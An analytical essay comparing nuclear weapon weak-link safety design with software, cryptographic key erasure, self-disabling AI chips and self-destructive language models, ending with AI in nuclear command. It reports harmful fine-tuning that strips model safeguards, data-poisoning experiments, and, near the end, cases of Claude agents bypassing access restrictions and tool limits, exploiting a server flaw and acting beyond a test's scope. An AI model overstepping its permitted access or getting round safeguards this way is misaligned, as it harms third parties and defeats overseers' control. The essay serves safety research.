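Predictability is harder to establish, because engineers cannot predict where a program's unknown faults are. Code does not melt or wear out, and a computer that runs the same program from the same starting state with the same input should give the same result every time, which makes it more consistent than any batch of plastic. But a program's faults are design mistakes, present from the day someone writes them, and they have no effect until a particular input sets them off. Engineers can predict what a mistake will do only once they know about it.

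Testing does not find every bug. If a check compares two 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Testing a few of a program's inputs also tells us less about the rest than measuring the melting point of a few samples tells us about the rest of a material. A program can handle payments of 999 and 1,001 dollars correctly and still get 1,000 wrong, because a programmer wrote "more than" instead of "at least".

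The order of failure is where software differs most from a weapon. Let M be the set of inputs that disable the payment module and C the set that defeat the check. If the inputs can arrive in any order, the module can be certain to fail first only if

C ⊆ M

Every input that defeats the check must also disable the module. Otherwise, an input that defeats only the check might arrive first. Heat meets the equivalent condition automatically. If a weak link fails at 200°C and a strong link at 600°C, any part that has reached 600°C has already passed 200°C. Inputs to a program have no order like this. Engineers could try to list every input that defeats the check and make sure the module fails on all of them, but if they had that list, they would repair the check instead.

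Some stresses on software rise steadily. A server uses more memory as it receives more requests. Engineers can make the payment module shut down at 80 per cent of capacity and reserve enough memory for the check to keep running. Under a growing load, the payment module can be quite dependably made to fail before the check. But the module starts again when the load falls, and a payment that gets through because of a wrong comparison uses no extra memory, so it would not trigger the shutdown.

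### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues more broadly against treating software like hardware. Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for almost forty years, also opposes using AI in nuclear command. She attributes the success in preventing accidental detonations to isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and to simple mechanical devices, and notes that the designers of these protections avoided software.

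She argues that most methods of safety analysis are 50 to 75 years old and assume that accidents happen because components fail. Analysts estimate how likely each component is to fail and combine the estimates. This is valid only if failures are random and components behave the same way together as they do alone. But software does not fail at random, and the parts of a complex system affect one another through feedback and other indirect routes. She concludes that a system can be unsafe even when every component is completely reliable.

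Her argument also applies to the calculations for weak links. Helton and colleagues' formulas require a distribution of failure times, which for a capacitor reflects real differences between parts. Copies of a program are identical, so there are no such differences to measure. An analyst could instead estimate how often a harmful input will arrive. That can work for a program in steady everyday use, where future inputs resemble past ones. It is least useful in an abnormal environment, where inputs may be unlike any the program has received before.

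Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost on 3 December 1999 as it came in to land. JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission, reconstructed the probable cause in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, so that the computer could switch off the engines at touchdown. Tests on Earth showed that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. The software counted a signal as a landing if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and most of the false signals lasted that long.

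The software stored the false signal until the lander was 40 metres above the surface, when it began checking for touchdown and would have shut down the engines at once. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

Leveson says that neither the legs nor the software "failed", because both did what their requirements specified. The review board was more critical of the software, finding that its designers' intention to have it ignore signals from before the check began "was not properly implemented". Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, offers an explanation that fits both accounts: the software was required to ignore false signals, but the requirement did not describe the ones from the legs. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements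 nor the test plans called for checking that such signals would do no harm.

Whether a program has failed when it satisfies an incomplete requirement depends partly on how "failure" is defined. Either way, no part broke during the descent, and the same software would have made the same mistake on a second lander. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, though it had little doubt about this one. Before the landing, engineers on a review team had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's account of the software and its testing satisfied them.

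Leveson gives another example, in which events happen in the wrong order. She takes it from a safety analysis of a real US missile defence system but presents it through a fictional one. A fire-control computer sends a "Fire Enable" command when it identifies a threat, and a "Fire Disable" command if the target turns out to be friendly. The two commands travel on different channels. If the first is delayed, they can arrive in reverse order and leave the launcher enabled. A broken component could cause the delay, but so could the system's design, even if every component works as specified.

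She thinks some software can be reliable. The program that controlled the Space Shuttle had very few errors in flight, which she credits to detailed requirements, extensive testing and NASA's close control of the work. Dalrymple (2025) is more optimistic, arguing in *flexHEG* that software with no exploitable bugs may be possible. He cites HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017.

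The best support for that optimism is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A proof can cover all 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers at once, much as a melting point applies to every fire. It can also establish an order, for example that the bank's program never sends a large payment before the check has approved it. This guarantee is stronger than any that testing could provide, but it is only as good as the specification. A proof that the lander's software met its written requirements might not have saved the mission, because those requirements did not describe the false signals. A proof also assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly, which an overheated processor may not do.

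### Processors that stop before an error spreads

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) proposed designing systems around a processor that halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside it. Such a processor has a guaranteed order of failure, at least by definition.

A year later, *Byzantine Generals in Action* described how to build something close to it. A fail-stop processor must halt instead of passing on a wrong result, other processors must be able to detect that it has halted, and part of its storage must survive so that they can read it. Schneider notes that real processors have none of these properties, so he builds one fail-stop processor out of several ordinary ones. To tolerate k failures, k + 1 processors run the same program and 2k + 1 processors each keep a copy of the storage that must survive.

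With k = 1, two processors run the program and three hold the storage. The system works as follows:

1. Both program processors calculate a result and ask to write it to storage.
2. The storage processors compare the two requests.
3. If the requests match, the storage processors record the result.
4. If the requests differ or one is missing, they tell both program processors to halt and accept no more writes from them.
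5. Anyone reading the storage takes the majority value, which is correct as long as no more than one of the three copies is wrong.

A result takes effect only after the comparison between processors, so a single faulty processor cannot get a wrong result through. This order does not depend on which part heats up faster, and it is the closest that ordinary computing comes to a proven order of failure.

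The proof holds only if there are no more than k failures. Schneider says that no finite amount of hardware can remove this limit, because enough failures could disable everything that detects errors. He also assumes that separate processors fail independently. A fire that heats them together undermines that assumption, as it does for two strong links.

Comparing two processors that run the same program gives no protection against design errors in that program, because both processors produce the same wrong result and the comparison detects no difference. If an error has a one in a thousand chance of making one processor fail, the whole system has the same chance of failing. Engineers can write a different program for each processor, but this costs more and helps only partly, because programmers who work separately often make similar mistakes.

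Schneider's design also assumes synchronised clocks and messages that arrive within a known time. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, point out that without a limit on delays, nobody can reliably tell a crashed processor from a slow one, so true fail-stop behaviour is impossible. They show how to build a substitute that no process inside the system could distinguish from true fail-stop behaviour. That may be enough for a database, but it may not be enough for a machine that can injure people, because they are outside the system and can be hurt by a processor that the others wrongly believe has crashed.

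Even a perfect fail-stop processor would make a poor weak link, because its purpose is to keep the system running. When one halts, others read its storage and take over its work, so the system can run without it. Schneider also suggests testing the halted hardware and returning whatever passes to service. A fail-stop processor is more like a strong link that locks after a wrong signal, since both block errors and leave the dangerous capability intact.

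### Erasing a key

Cryptographic modules, which store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data, come closer to having a real weak link. Encrypted data can't be read without the key, so destroying a key of a few dozen bytes can make any amount of data useless.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the US government standard also known as FIPS 140-3, sets four security levels for these modules. It adopts the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The 2025 edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, defines "environmental failure protection" as features that prevent a security breach when conditions go outside the module's normal operating range. According to *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a guide from the security company SecureW2, modules at the highest level must detect and respond to changes in voltage and temperature, and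 must erase all sensitive data as soon as anyone tries to break in.

Suppose, using invented temperatures, that a module's circuits work correctly up to 125°C, but above that its access controls may start to make errors and release a key to someone who should not have it. Its designers therefore add a sensor and a circuit that overwrites the key at 100°C, before the access controls become unreliable. The data cannot be used without the key, and the erasure is permanent if there is no other copy. The sensor sits beside the circuits it protects, so it is exposed to roughly the same heat.

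The main difference from a melting capacitor, which heat destroys directly, is that erasing the key requires a sensor that measures the temperature correctly and an erasing circuit that works and has power. In Brewer's terms, this is an active safety feature, not a passive one. If a voltage surge destroyed the erasing circuit first, the key would survive. Designers can reduce this dependence by keeping the key in memory that loses its contents without power. They can also derive the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the module's enclosure. This comes closest to a true weak link, because breaking the enclosure also changes the key, so the original is lost.

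NIST warns that meeting its standard is not enough to make a module secure. The standard's four levels are explicitly qualitative, and it gives no probability comparable to Walske's one in a million.

Fuses inside chips make erasure harder to reverse. Each is a tiny conductor that a strong current permanently alters to record one bit. Chip makers use them to store keys and to prevent devices from running old, insecure software. A chip can destroy a key stored this way by blowing the fuses that are still intact, about half of them in a typical 128-bit key, so that every bit reads the same. Marvell's *Self-Destructing Encryption Keys and Static and Dynamic Entropy in One Chip* describes a chip maker's presentation of self-destructing keys at an engineering conference.

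Unlike a household fuse, a chip fuse usually blows because a control circuit sends it a current. The material makes the failure permanent, but its timing depends on the circuit, and if the circuit never sends the current, the key stays where it is.

### AI chips that disable themselves

Some researchers want to build similar protection into the chips that run AI models. *flexHEG*, the title of Dalrymple's talk, stands for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would combine a small trusted processor, which checks how an AI chip is used, with an enclosure that detects tampering. Governments or companies could then verify that the chip was following agreed rules. If someone opened the enclosure, the hardware could erase its keys or disable the chip.

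In this arrangement the enclosure is the barrier and the chip or its keys are the weak link, but an attacker chooses the stress. Unlike a fire, an attacker will look for a way to defeat the barrier while leaving the weak link intact, such as a way in that the sensors do not cover. Tests against known methods of attack provide little evidence about resistance to new ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-funded attackers, possibly including governments, as an open challenge.

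A more drastic option is to destroy the chip. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk, argues that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys. The speaker reports eight tests with small explosives on or near a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Four destroyed the chip, and the others left it intact, knocked it loose or had no clear effect. The speaker concludes that the method is reliable when properly arranged, but each arrangement was tested only once, which is not enough to show that. The outcome depended on the arrangement, as it did with the soldered joints of the 1950s. The method also adds a hazard, which was the objection to Stevens's early idea of setting off a weapon's high explosive on purpose.

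Self-disabling chips also face the "Always/Never" problem. If each chip has a one in ten thousand chance of a false alarm in a year, a data centre with 100,000 chips will lose about ten a year to false alarms. A false alarm in a military system could be far more serious. According to *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, by the security company Eclypsium, a US presidential memorandum signed on 5 June 2026 aims to ensure that no company or foreign adversary can, without authorisation, disable a system that troops depend on. The government could still authorise a self-disabling chip, but it would have to trust that the chip's maker had not kept a way to trigger it.

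### Encrypted model weights in an overheating server

An AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces. Suppose a company encrypts the weights on disk and keeps the key in a cryptographic module. When the server starts, it uses the key to decrypt the weights into its working memory. A filter on a separate chip then checks every command from the model and blocks the forbidden ones. The filter is the barrier, and the harm is a forbidden command that gets past it.

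The module erases the key at 100°C, and the filter chip works reliably up to 125°C. When the cooling system breaks down, everything starts at 60°C and warms by 5°C a minute. The key is gone after 8 minutes and the filter becomes unreliable after 13, which seems to leave a margin of 5 minutes. The table shows how this design does on the five conditions, and what happens if an unusual input defeats the filter while the server is cool.

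| Condition | The server overheats | An input defeats the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Fails while the decrypted weights are in memory | Fails for the same reason |
| Permanent | Holds only if no copy of the key or weights can replace the lost one | Nothing has been erased |
| Predictable | Holds if the sensor and erasing circuit work | Fails, because nothing triggers the erasure |
| Earlier | The key goes first, but the model keeps running | Fails |
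| Same stress | Holds if the module and filter heat up together | Fails, because the input produces no extra heat |

The server needs the key only when it loads the weights. After 8 minutes the key is gone, but the model is still running from the decrypted weights in memory. At 13 minutes the filter becomes unreliable while the model still works, which is the equivalent of loss of assured safety in a weapon. The company could fix this by having the same sensor cut power to the working memory, erasing the weights. It could also use hardware that decrypts each part of the weights only when it is used, though that would probably slow the model down.

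Backup copies are a more stubborn problem. If there are n usable copies of the model, the weak link has failed only when the last one has gone:

t_W = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

That time may never come for a copy in another building, because that building is not hot. The weapon definition of permanence allows a person to restore the model from a backup later, just as it allows a technician to replace a melted capacitor. But data centres often restart a failed program automatically on another machine. If the restarted model sends its commands through the same overheated filter, the backup has undone the weak link's failure during the accident.

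Putting every copy in the same heat would not fully solve this. If each of 100 copies had its own module, and each module erased its key 999 times in 1,000, the chance that at least one key survived would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or nearly one in ten, even with independent failures. Deleting the spare copies would help, but companies keep them because losing the only copy of an expensive model would be a disaster of another kind.

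An input that defeats the filter is worse, because no choice of temperature helps. The chips stay cool, the voltage stays normal and the key stays in place while the forbidden command goes out. The company could add a detector that erases the key whenever it finds a forbidden command the filter has missed. But that detector would be a second filter with unknown faults of its own, and it would have to catch every input the first one let through, which is the condition C ⊆ M again. Self-destructive models, which are meant to lose their general abilities if further training removes their safeguards, are an attempt to meet a similar condition inside the weights.

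## Whether trained models lose safeguards or abilities first

A large language model learns both to answer questions and to refuse harmful requests through training that adjusts its weights. Its safeguard, the learned tendency to refuse, is therefore stored among the same weights as its abilities, and anyone who can change those weights can damage either. A self-destructive model should lose its general abilities before its safeguard fails. Researchers can check this by measuring both.

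In most of their experiments, the stress is harmful fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on harmful questions paired with compliant answers.

### The order in an undefended model

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) measured both kinds of damage in Llama-2-7B, Meta's publicly released model with about seven billion weights. To measure harmfulness, they asked the model harmful questions and had a classifier score the answers from 0 to 100. To measure general ability, they averaged the model's scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge, school science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. Random guessing would score about 25 on this average.

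Before any attack, the model scored 5.0 for harmfulness and 51.6 for ability. In one test, the strongest fine-tuning raised harmfulness to 77.5 and lowered ability only to 48.9, so the model lost about a tenth of its lead over random guessing. Its safeguards had failed while nearly all of its ability remained, which is equivalent to loss of assured safety in a weapon. Even the weakest setting raised harmfulness to 27.1 without reducing ability, which was 51.9.

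Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which such an attack removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo using ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

Training can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards before its abilities. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended model on 2,000 questions that sounded sensitive but were harmless. The model had refused every unsafe request in a separate test, but after fine-tuning it refused only 90 per cent of them, while its ability rose slightly.

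Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *CTRAP*. A model that can reason and learn quickly needs little training to pick up the pattern in a set of harmful answers, because it can apply abilities it already has. They tested two defences that try to erase harmful knowledge. Both held up at the start of harmful fine-tuning, but after 400 steps the defended models were about as harmful as an undefended one. The models could easily replace the erased knowledge as long as they kept their general abilities.

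### Making general ability the weak link

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) coined the term "self-destructing model" in *Self-Destructing Models*. Writing soon after Meta's first Llama model had leaked online despite restrictions on access, they wanted a last layer of protection that would still work once strangers held the weights. They proposed training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task would take more data or computing, ideally so much that an adversary would rather start from scratch. In a small experiment, they largely prevented a BERT-style model, an older and much smaller kind of language model, from learning to identify people's gender, while leaving it able to learn to classify their professions.

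Despite the name, nothing in this model breaks. It resists one task and keeps its other abilities, so it has a stronger barrier but no weak link. Henderson and colleagues promised only to make attacks harder. The methods published in 2025 are closer to the weapon designers' principle, because they don't block harmful training but are meant to make it ruin the whole model.

Wang and colleagues call their method SEAM. It relies on the way training changes a model. At each step, a program calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the model's error fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. A small step of harmful training, of size η, changes the error on ordinary tasks by about

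ΔL_b ≈ −η × ‖g_h‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, cos φ is positive and harmful training also makes the model slightly better at ordinary tasks. If they point in opposite directions, cos φ is negative and every harmful step makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM prepares the weights so that the gradients oppose each other, by minimising

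L = L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos φ

The numbers α and β set the weight of the last two terms.

- L_unlearn pushes the model away from harmful answers. An attacker then needs more steps to teach them, and those extra steps do more damage.
- L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful questions. It also keeps L_unlearn from wrecking the model before release.
- cos φ sets the harmful and ordinary gradients against each other.

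Minimising the last term exactly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to calculate for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing ordinary gradients at two nearby settings of the weights. They prove an upper limit on the error that shrinks as the two settings move closer together, although in practice settings that are too close cause numerical errors.

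They also removed the terms one at a time. Without L_refuse, the model did little better than guessing. Without cos φ, attacks barely reduced the model's ability, so this term creates the weak link. Its strength, β, also matters. When they cut β to a hundredth of its usual value, the model scored 67.5 for harmfulness and 47.3 for ability after a strong attack, so the safeguard again failed first. With β at a tenth of its usual value, the same attack reduced harmfulness to 0.0 and ability to 25.1. The developer has to set β correctly, much as a weapon designer has to choose a capacitor material that melts early enough.

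CTRAP, a method developed by Yi and colleagues, simulates an attack during safety training. It calculates how one step of harmful fine-tuning would change the model's weights, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would answer every prompt with the word "error" after that step. Yi and colleagues expect the damage to build up gradually as an attacker continues fine-tuning, and they expect ordinary fine-tuning not to trigger it. They tested CTRAP on three models with seven to nine billion weights each.

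*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses only training examples, which teach the model to answer harmful questions with well-written text about something else. A question about killing someone might get instructions for making coffee. An attacker who wants harmful answers has to make these well-written answers less likely, which should damage the model's ability to write well in general. Chen and colleagues prove that harmful training can lower general ability, but only in a simplified model under three assumptions. The proof shows that this happens in some settings, but not that a real language model is in one of them.

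Token Buncher, a 2026 method by Feng and colleagues, extends the idea to harmful reinforcement learning, in which an attacker rewards harmful answers instead of supplying examples of them.

### What the tests of SEAM found

Like a weapon's capacitor, the model's general ability has to survive normal use. SEAM largely preserved this ability in Llama-2-7B, which scored 50.8 with the defence before any attack, against 51.6 for the original. Users could still fine-tune the defended model for ordinary purposes. After such training, it correctly classified the sentiment of 94.4 per cent of film reviews, against 94.0 for the original, and solved 17.3 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 18.8.

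Wang and colleagues prepared the model with 4,000 harmful questions and 4,000 ordinary instructions, then attacked it with 1,000 other harmful examples. They repeated the main attacks 20 times with different random starting points. Under the two strongest attacks, average harmfulness was at most 0.2 and ability fell to about 26, hardly better than guessing. The damaged model produced strings of common words and punctuation. The standard deviation of ability across repeats was less than one point, so the collapse is dependable for these attacks on this model.

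A weapon's weak link also has to work in fires that nobody has tested. In the nearest equivalent test for SEAM, Wang and colleagues prepared the model with seven categories of harmful question and attacked it with seven others. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

| Strength of attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
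|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 4 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability is above 30. They conclude that SEAM remains effective against unfamiliar kinds of harm, and at the strongest setting it clearly does. But the weakest attack left the defended model with a harmfulness of 11.7 and an ability of 49.7, which meets their definition of compromised.

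Harmfulness was only slightly above 10. Its standard deviation in the repeated tests was up to 1.2 points, so another run might have scored below 10. The defended model was also less than half as harmful as the undefended one at the same setting. If ability is the weak link, the order of failure is still a problem, because ability fell below 30 only under the strongest of the five attacks. At strengths 2 to 4, the model was still capable by this definition, and its low harmfulness kept it safe.

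Some other models crossed the line even when the attack used familiar kinds of harm. One attack left a Llama model with three billion weights at 17.5 for harmfulness and 40.4 for ability. Another left a Llama model with eight billion weights at 12.6 and 35.5. A small Qwen model from Alibaba reached 52.5 for harmfulness under one attack, but its ability fell to 25.7. The method aims for this last outcome, in which the barrier has failed but the model is useless.

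These scores were also measured only at the end of each attack. A model that finishes at 0.0 and 26.6 could have been both harmful and capable halfway through, just as a weapon with both links melted may have spent a minute in the dangerous state. To rule this out, researchers have to measure the model repeatedly during training.

The damage seems to last. Wang and colleagues took a ruined model with an ability score of 24.5 and trained it fifty times over on 10,000 examples, using ordinary examples, harmful ones or a mixture. The best result was 25.8, far short of the original 51.6. They argue that a full repair might cost as much as training a new model. But an attacker who ruins one copy can go back to the file they downloaded.

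One attack that Wang and colleagues tried succeeded almost as often against the defended model as against the original, although extra training on refusals cut the attack's success rate to 36 per cent. They name three further limits. SEAM needs a set of ordinary examples, and choosing them better might strengthen its effect. Attackers may design new attacks to get around the protection, for example by targeting one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities. Nobody has shown that SEAM works on very large models, and the largest in these tests had eight billion weights.

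The analogy would also be weaker for attacks aimed at a single task. A weapon cannot detonate without its capacitor, but a model that has become poor at four multiple-choice tests might still do what an attacker wants, because general ability is an average over many skills and a particular harm may need only a few.

### Tests with longer training

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) measured models repeatedly during an attack. They applied six defences, including CTRAP and SDD but not SEAM, to four models. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the set at each of three learning rates. In each of the 72 runs, they recorded harmfulness and ability at 21 points, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

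In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On one Llama model at the highest learning rate, the six defences made almost no difference to harmfulness by the end of training, when it was between 0.515 and 0.527 with a defence and 0.528 without one.

CTRAP's result on a model called Zephyr bears most directly on the order of failure. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while ability, which was supposed to collapse, fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. If guessing scores about 0.25 on these tests, the model kept roughly three-quarters of its lead over guessing. It was also about as harmful as the undefended Llama.

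Another defence, VAA, produced something closer to the right order, although it was designed to resist harmful training, not to destroy the model. On a Qwen model, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended Zephyr started with an ability of 0.425, against 0.664 for the original, so it had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before any attack. A developer would have to accept a much worse model for that protection, a severe form of the "Always/Never" problem.

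Zloczower and colleagues explain the failures by noting that a developer has to finish the defence before release, and an attacker can then decide how long to train. Each defence protects the model near its released weights or against a short simulated attack, and enough training moves the weights outside the range it covers. The formula behind SEAM has a similar limit because it predicts the effect of one small step, and the weights and gradients change over many steps.

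Their evidence has limits too. They did each run only once, with one set of harmful examples, and measured ability with 600 questions. They did not test SEAM, so the evidence for it still comes from its inventors' own tests. The inventors did run some longer attacks. None of the resulting models met their definition of compromised, but two came close, with harmfulness of 9.7 and 9.9 and ability around 40.

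### Whether more stress does more damage

In their calculations for weak and strong links, engineers assume that stress only rises, which lets them order failures by temperature. To do the same for a model, researchers would need a measure of harmful training on which a higher value always means at least as much damage.

Stronger attacks did not always produce higher harmfulness scores. In the test with unfamiliar harms, SEAM's score fell from 11.7 under the weakest attack to 1.5 under the next weakest. For the eight-billion-weight Llama, the scores under five attacks of increasing strength were 6.6, 12.6, 0.0, 16.0 and 0.0.

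Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that the share of harmful examples in the training data can also fail as a measure of dose, although it looks like a more natural one. In their main experiment, the unwanted trait is a harmless habit of answering in German. They told one copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, with no German words, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on a mix of these "poisoned" examples and clean ones, which were number lists written for other users by a copy without the German instruction. The training set always had 30,000 examples.

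With no poisoned examples, the second copy never answered Michael in German. It did so 58.7 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned, but again never did when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples supply a contrast. If every example is poisoned, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always appear together, and training links the German habit mainly to the task. The habit then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the best explanation. In their simple model of this process, the fraction of the trait that the second copy shows in conversation with Michael is

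L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and q = 1, a set of 30,000 poisoned examples gives L ≈ 0.03. Replacing 21,000 of them with clean examples raises L to about 0.81. The formula reproduces the rise and fall, but it can't account for a different model that learned the habit from 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones.

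The effect also occurs with a harmful trait, though it is weaker. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on a grading script, paired with an instruction that asks only for a passing grade. When the model received the same instruction with unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time before training and 6.7 per cent after training on these examples alone. The rate rose to 15.7 per cent when only a fifth of the examples were of this kind. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near its original level, so a safety test that used only ordinary instructions would have missed the change.

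Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small models and did not test self-destructive ones, so their results don't show that dilution defeats SEAM or CTRAP. The results do undermine the assumption that purely harmful training data is the worst case and that testing on it therefore covers milder cases. Wang and colleagues also tested SEAM on mixed data. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the defended model's harmfulness was 9.5, just under the line, and its ability was 50.8. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 76.6, so the defence helped a great deal, but it did so by strengthening the safeguard, and the model's ability did not fail.

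### Agents that work around restrictions

A model's restraint can also fail without any change to its weights. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by using software and websites, and they often run into restrictions that block their progress. If agents had a weak link for this kind of stress, they would stop working before they bypassed the restriction.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models did the opposite. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction, either by getting data that should have required an access token or a fee, or by using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted sensitive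 forms on real websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one such form, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier. The restriction failed while the model's abilities were intact, and the model needed those abilities to get around it. The weak link in a self-destructive model would not have helped, because it makes abilities collapse only under harmful fine-tuning, and nobody was fine-tuning these models.

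*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual protections against cyberattacks were switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

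That is 21 per cent, and if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 per cent. The other 34 runs had no such actions. So there is no known level of stress at which this model's restraint fails, only a chance of failure in each run. If that chance is 21 per cent, ten independent runs would include at least one failure about 90 per cent of the time.

### A measured tendency and a melting point

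A capacitor's melting temperature follows from its material. Nothing comparable explains a harmfulness score of 5.0 or a failure rate of 21 per cent, each of which summarises how one model behaved on a particular set of questions or tasks, as judged in a particular way. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead of their classifier, one of SEAM's scores fell from 5.5 to 2.0 with no change to the model.

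The opposed gradients in SEAM are the nearest thing to a material property in these experiments. Researchers can measure them and adjust them through β, and the formula explains why the first steps of harmful training should hurt general ability. But the gradients depend on the examples used to calculate them, and the attacker's examples may differ from the developer's. The gradients also change during training in ways that developers can't predict, whereas a capacitor used as a weak link needs a predictable melting point.

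Without such an explanation, developers have to rely on counting failures in tests. As with a weapon's safety subsystem, they would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show that a model oversteps less than once in a thousand runs. Running a model 3,000 times costs much less than burning 3,000 capacitors, but the result would apply only to that version of the model and to tasks like those in the test. Weapon designers can use the same material in every capacitor for decades, whereas developers would have to repeat the test each time further training changed the model's weights.

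## Whether an inoperable system is a safe one in nuclear command

Even if developers solved these problems and built a model that always stopped working before its safeguards failed, its stopping could do harm in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The same order of failure is enough for a warhead, because a warhead that cannot work cannot detonate.

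The armed services no longer need a warhead to work after an accident, but NC3 must keep working. In *On the Precipice*, a study of the US system, former Pentagon adviser Hays (2026) writes that it must function "under the most extreme and existential conditions imaginable". A nuclear attack is an abnormal environment for NC3, and also when leaders would need it most.

### What silence can mean

If warning systems stop working, leaders may not learn of a real attack in time to respond. If communications fail, orders to retaliate or to hold back may not arrive. Hays notes that commanders can recall bombers but cannot disable a land-based missile after launch. If a bomber loses its communications link after receiving an attack order, an order to turn back may never reach the crew.

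Nuclear deterrence depends on rivals believing that a country can retaliate, so a command system that cannot launch is not necessarily safe. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, of a workshop with 30 specialists, reports that someone there raised the idea that an AI agent could take over and prevent a launch. If the launch was a mistake, that would avert a catastrophe. But a rival that learned of such an agent might stop believing that the country could retaliate.

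Leaders may also mistake a failure for an attack. Hays reports that China and Russia are deploying weapons that threaten satellites, so a satellite that stops transmitting may have failed or been attacked. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that a country losing satellites in a conventional war could see the loss as a strategic threat, especially if its nuclear forces also used them.

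How alarming a silence is depends on the situation. Let a be the chance of an attack on a given day and f the chance that an ordinary fault silences the system that day. If an attack would always silence it, then

P(attack given silence) = a / (a + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose, using invented figures, that faults silence the system ten times a year, so that f is about 0.027. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, the chance that a silence means an attack is about one in 27,000. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a hundred, the chance that a silence means an attack rises to 27 per cent. A weak link would cause additional shutdowns, and might well do so during a crisis, when the system receives unusual inputs.

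A loss of communications can be even more dangerous if an automated system responds to it. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of MIT describes Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. If loss of contact with leaders is one of the conditions in such a system, a failed communications link helps to enable a launch.

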